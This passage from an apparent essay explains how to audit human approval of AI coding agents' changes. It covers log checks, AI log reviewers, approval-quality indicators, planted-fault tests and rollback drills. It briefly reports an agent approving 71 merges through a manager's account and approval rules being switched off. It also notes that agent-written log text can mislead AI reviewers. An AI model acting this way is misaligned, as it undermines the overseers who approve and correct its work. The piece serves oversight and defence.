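        alert("Plan applied without approval")
```

This checks every change rather than a sample, and would quickly expose an agent using a stray key. The provider's own automation also makes changes, such as starting extra servers at busy times, so the team has to list those as exceptions. The longer the list, the easier it is for an intruder to make changes unnoticed. The program also would not have flagged the newsletter's wildcard, because that change had an approved plan and went through the pipeline.

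Someone has to judge whether a change matched the request. A person could pick three changes at random each day and follow each one from the request to the provider's log, which might take an hour. This would also test the record. If 2% of changes have a missing or false link, the chance of finding at least one is 70% after 60 traces, or 20 working days. Reaching 95% takes 149 traces, or about ten weeks. Sampling can show that records are often incomplete, but it will probably miss a single bad change.

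AI can read far more of the log. When OpenAI's security software flags unusual behaviour by Codex, another agent examines the original request, the commands, the approvals and their results. It gives its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem. OpenAI hasn't published how often this agent is wrong. The review also starts with an alert, so a change that doesn't trigger one, like the newsletter's wildcard, may go unexamined. A team could have an AI compare every request with the permissions the resulting change granted.

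The agent under examination wrote some of the text in the logs, and that text could mislead the AI that reads them, just as comments addressed to a reviewer could sway a machine that approves code. The AI reading the logs should not be able to edit them. Its summaries should not replace them, since NIST's catalogue requires that tools for condensing logs leave the original content and order intact. People can then check the original entries, including those from sessions in which the AI found nothing wrong.

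## Testing whether human approval is real

From the record of run 4127, an auditor can learn who approved the newsletter program's wildcard permission, but not whether that person would have refused any change at all. A manager who relies on approvals to keep agents in check needs to know this. An approval is real if it passes four tests:

1. The reviewer could have understood the change. They had the plan, and they knew the system well enough to see what the plan would do to it.
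2. They had time to examine it.
3. They could have refused without penalty. Nobody would have bypassed the refusal or held the delay against them.
4. They would have refused a bad change.

An auditor can test whether reviewers are free to refuse changes by checking what happened after each of the last twenty refusals. The change's author may have fixed it, or someone may have bypassed the reviewer. At Bashi AI, the start-up that Manji describes, a script once set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Reviewers have little power if anyone can do this. It also helps if someone other than their manager asks reviewers whether they feel pressure to approve. Manji, who managed the two engineers in the survey, concedes that this may have softened their criticism.

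It is hardest to establish whether a reviewer would have refused a bad change, because careful and careless approvals of a good change look the same.

### What review records can show

The easiest evidence to collect is in the code-hosting service's records. They can reveal approvals that cannot have been real, such as one given twenty seconds after a 3,000-line change arrived, but they can rarely prove that an approval was real.

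A refusal rate is the share of proposals that reviewers turn down, and a revision rate is the share they send back for changes. Zero refusals in hundreds of changes is suspicious. But counting every request that closed without a merge as a refusal can greatly overstate the refusal rate. Barrak and colleagues found that maintainers merged about half of the bots' requests. Of the unmerged requests, 69.6% had been replaced by newer ones, and maintainers had explicitly rejected only 1.4%. An auditor should therefore count only refusals with a stated reason. Even then, the rate may be low because policy rules stop bad changes before reviewers see them.

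Review minutes per hundred lines show whether reviewers had time to read a change. In the earlier example with ten reviewers, the figure fell from 21 when people wrote the changes to 1.7 when agents did. Review time is usually measured from the start of a review to the merge, as in AWS's *Metrics for code review*, but this is the wrong measure because it includes time when nobody is reading. Meta (2022) chose to track "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change, and expected it to fall if they began rubber-stamping. Even Eyeball Time can include time when a reviewer has left the window open over lunch. Dividing by line count can also inflate the figure for short changes. A reviewer who approves the one-line encryption edit after 30 seconds has spent the equivalent of 50 minutes per hundred lines.

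An auditor can find approvals given before the plan existed by comparing the time of each approval with the time the pipeline saved the plan. An early approval may be harmless if the reviewer saw a preview with the same actions. Even a perfect approval record is weak evidence that humans approved the changes. During Bashi AI's two weeks of full enforcement, every merge into the main branch had an earlier approval of the exact version merged, including the 71 merges whose only approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

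The share of approvals without a comment is easy to measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with a written human review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the typical reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled. That suggests less thorough review, although a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write. Comments are also weaker evidence of review than they used to be, because agents can write them. One Bashi AI engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. Agents draft such reviews there, so the text doesn't show how closely anyone read the changes.

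Commits added after approval show how often the approved version differed from the final one. At Bashi AI, later commits cancelled 106 approvals in less than three weeks, affecting a quarter of all pull requests. In 29 cases, the commit only brought the branch up to date with the main one. In 51, someone had rewritten the branch's history, and in 26, someone had added new commits. An auditor should check whether the plan changed, because the reviewer needed to see any changed plan again.

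Counting the faults found later in approved changes comes closest to measuring what a manager cares about. This means tracing each fault back to the change that introduced it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* did this for merged work by agents and by people, and found mostly insignificant differences. But the method counts only faults that somebody noticed. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly while written reviews became much rarer. The reviews that were no longer written may have caught little, or faults may have been building up unnoticed.

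Averages can also hide the changes that matter most. In projects that sometimes skipped review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Maintainers may have sensibly skipped review for safer changes. An auditor should therefore calculate each indicator separately for the changes that the team's risk sorting sends to human reviewers.

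### Planting known faults

A planted-fault test measures how reviewers respond to bad changes, which none of these indicators can do because nobody knows how many bad changes the reviewers saw. The organisers take ordinary past proposals, add one serious fault to each, and send them to the usual reviewers in an environment that cannot reach production. Then they count how many faults the reviewers catch.

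Suppose the web shop's organisers plant 60 faults and the reviewers catch 45, or 75%. Sixty faults are only a sample, so the true rate may be higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a plausible range. If *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of faults and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

> range = [ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)
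>
> = 63% to 84%

Out of a hundred such faults, reviewers would therefore miss somewhere between 16 and 37.

Smaller tests give wider ranges. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI checker at first identified 10 of 12 planted defects, which gives a range of 55% to 95%. Even 60 faults are too few to reliably detect a modest decline. If the shop's reviewers catch 39 of 60 next year, the ten-point drop could easily be due to chance. The organisers would need about 330 faults in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size.

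A test with 60 planted faults can still reveal large differences between kinds of fault. Suppose the organisers plant twenty data deletions, twenty open ports and twenty needless permissions, and reviewers catch 19, 18 and 8 of them respectively. That is 75% overall but only 40% for permissions. The 95% confidence interval for permissions, 22% to 61%, lies entirely below the intervals for deletions and ports.

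The organisers should also include sound changes, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every fault. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested several AI models as reviewers of scientific code. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached them, and rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. The organisers should also read the reasons for each refusal, since a reviewer may refuse a faulty change over something harmless and never notice the fault.

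### Results from airports and code-review experiments

Airports have long tested their staff this way. X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these planted pictures, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, and those who did better on the planted pictures also did better in the covert tests. But screeners scored higher on the planted pictures, so those scores overstated how many real items they would catch.

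The airport study also shows how much data it takes to judge one person. About 100 planted pictures per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but a score that affects someone's job needs about 200 or more. If ten reviewers share 60 planted faults, each gets six, and a reviewer who catches four could have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 90%. The web shop can therefore use its test to judge the review arrangement but not individual reviewers.

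In two online experiments, developers reviewed short programs containing planted security flaws. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) gave each of 146 developers a program with one of two flaws. *Less is More* (2022) put two other flaws in one program and told some of its 150 participants to focus on security.

| Year | Planted flaw | Instruction | Reviewers who caught it |
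|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A user's text can become a database command | Ordinary review | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| 2021 | Nothing checks a quantity that a user enters | Ordinary review | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| 2022 | The program copies passwords into an error log | Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| 2022 | The program copies passwords into an error log | Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| 2022 | The program protects passwords with a broken method | Ordinary review | 7 of 33 (21%) |
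| 2022 | The program protects passwords with a broken method | Focus on security | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Planted faults must resemble real ones because reviewers catch some kinds of fault far more often than others. Reviewers caught the database flaw, a textbook example, three times as often as the unchecked quantity. A test that uses only textbook faults, such as a login port open to the whole internet, will produce an inflated score. The organisation's own incidents and near misses are a better source of faults to plant.

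Reviewers can also notice that a fault was planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of planted X-ray pictures and saw artificial-looking traces in 24% of them. In a pull request, an unfamiliar account or a missing ticket might reveal the test. If faults are reused, reviewers can learn to recognise them. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the pictures.

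Alertness also matters. In the table, telling reviewers to focus on security raised the catch rate for the logged passwords from 3% to 46%. Reviewers who suspect a test will probably read more carefully than usual too. Frequent planting keeps them alert and makes faults less rare, which helps because people miss rare things more often. Airports plant pictures partly for this reason, and the airport in the study aimed to put them in 2.9% of bags. If the shop's reviewers examine thirty risky changes each working day, one planted fault a day would be a similar rate, and planting all 60 would take twelve weeks. The score describes ordinary review only if planting continues at that rate, because reviewers will probably catch fewer faults if it stops.

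Warning reviewers that they missed a fault and letting them look again can show why they missed it. Researchers in the 2021 experiment told participants that the program contained a security flaw and let them review it again. Of the 28 who had missed the database flaw, 13 then found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. Reviewers who find a fault after a warning probably needed more time or attention at first, while those who still miss it may not know what to look for.

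Reviewers should take the test with the AI tools they normally use. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted faults. They found a median of 50% of the faults, whether they started from scratch or from a ChatGPT review that had found 42% on average. Those given the AI review looked mostly at the lines it had flagged. The study suggests showing people an AI review only after they have submitted their own. Current AI reviewers are much better, but that may make people even more likely to stop at what the AI found.

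### Keeping a planted fault from being applied

Approval is what the pipeline waits for, so a planted fault that gets past a reviewer could reach production. The safest arrangement is a copy of the repository whose pipeline has keys only to a test account. Reviewers behave more naturally in their ordinary queue, but planting faults there requires several barriers:

- The organisers put every planted commit on a protected list, and the pipeline refuses to merge or apply anything that contains one.
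- Once the reviewer has decided, software reveals the test, closes the pull request and deletes the branch, so that no agent copies the faulty text.
- Someone outside the review team can see all open planted faults and withdraw them at once, for example during an outage.
- Before the first real test, the organisers plant a harmless label, have someone approve it and confirm that the pipeline does not apply it.

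If the organisers add a fault to a genuine new proposal, someone must afterwards review the version without the fault. When an airport screener reports a planted picture, the machine removes it and the screener must examine the bag again. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume such a bag is safe.

### Two drills

An approver who understood a change should be able to explain it a week later. In the explanation drill, an examiner picks one of last week's approvals at random and, without advance notice, gives the approver five minutes with the pull request and plan. The examiner then asks what the change did to the running system, who wanted it, what could have gone wrong and how to reverse it. For the newsletter change, a good answer would mention that the program could now read customers' invoices.

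If approvers can't explain a change with the plan in front of them, they probably didn't understand it when they approved it. Approvers who can explain it may have worked it out during the five minutes, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The examiner should also ask what the approver read personally and what they left to agents. Manji recommends asking this from time to time and stating what an approval should mean.

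The second drill tests whether people can still take back an approval. It runs on a realistic copy of the system while agents are working on it. An examiner declares a two-week-old change harmful and starts a clock. Without an agent's help, the team has to stop every agent, find out what now depends on the change, reverse it and show that the later work survived. This is harder than rehearsing a restore from backup, because the system keeps changing until someone stops the agents. If a new change arrives every four minutes, a team that takes 40 minutes to stop the agents has ten more changes to sort through.

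The examiner should check the provider's log for anything the agents did after the team reported that the agents had stopped. The time limit for a reversal should depend on the possible harm. If the shop can close for two hours without serious harm, a reversal that takes three hours is a failure.

### Acting on the results

Managers should set the minimum catch rate they will accept before the test, because it is easy to excuse a disappointing result afterwards. They should compare that minimum with the bottom of the confidence interval for the result. For example, catching 45 of 60 faults is good evidence that reviewers catch at least 60% of such faults, but not that they catch at least 70%.

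| Finding | What it implies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss planted faults but find them after a warning | They lack time or attention | Fewer changes: lower the cap on agents' open pull requests |
| Reviewers miss faults even after a warning, or can't explain what they approved | They don't understand this kind of change | Stricter rules: block it automatically unless a specialist approves |
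| Reviewers catch deletions but miss needless permissions | Their approval protects data but not access | Narrower permissions: stop the pipeline from granting new access through agents' changes |
| Reviewers refuse many sound changes | They catch faults partly by refusing indiscriminately | Stricter rules: return proposals that lack a clear purpose or plan, then repeat the test |
| Approvals come before the plan, or agents submit them | Perhaps no person approved what the pipeline applied | Stricter rules: tie each approval to a saved plan, and accept it only from an account that no agent can use |
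| Managers or agents bypass refusals | Reviewers can't really refuse | Suspension of agent changes until agents can't switch off the approval rule and managers stop overriding it |
| The team can't stop the agents or reverse a change in time | A fault that gets past review could do lasting harm | Suspension of agent changes to that system until the team passes the drill |
| Reviewers catch most faults of every kind, accept sound changes and pass both drills | Approval works at the present volume | No new limits, but another test when the volume rises or the agents' model changes |
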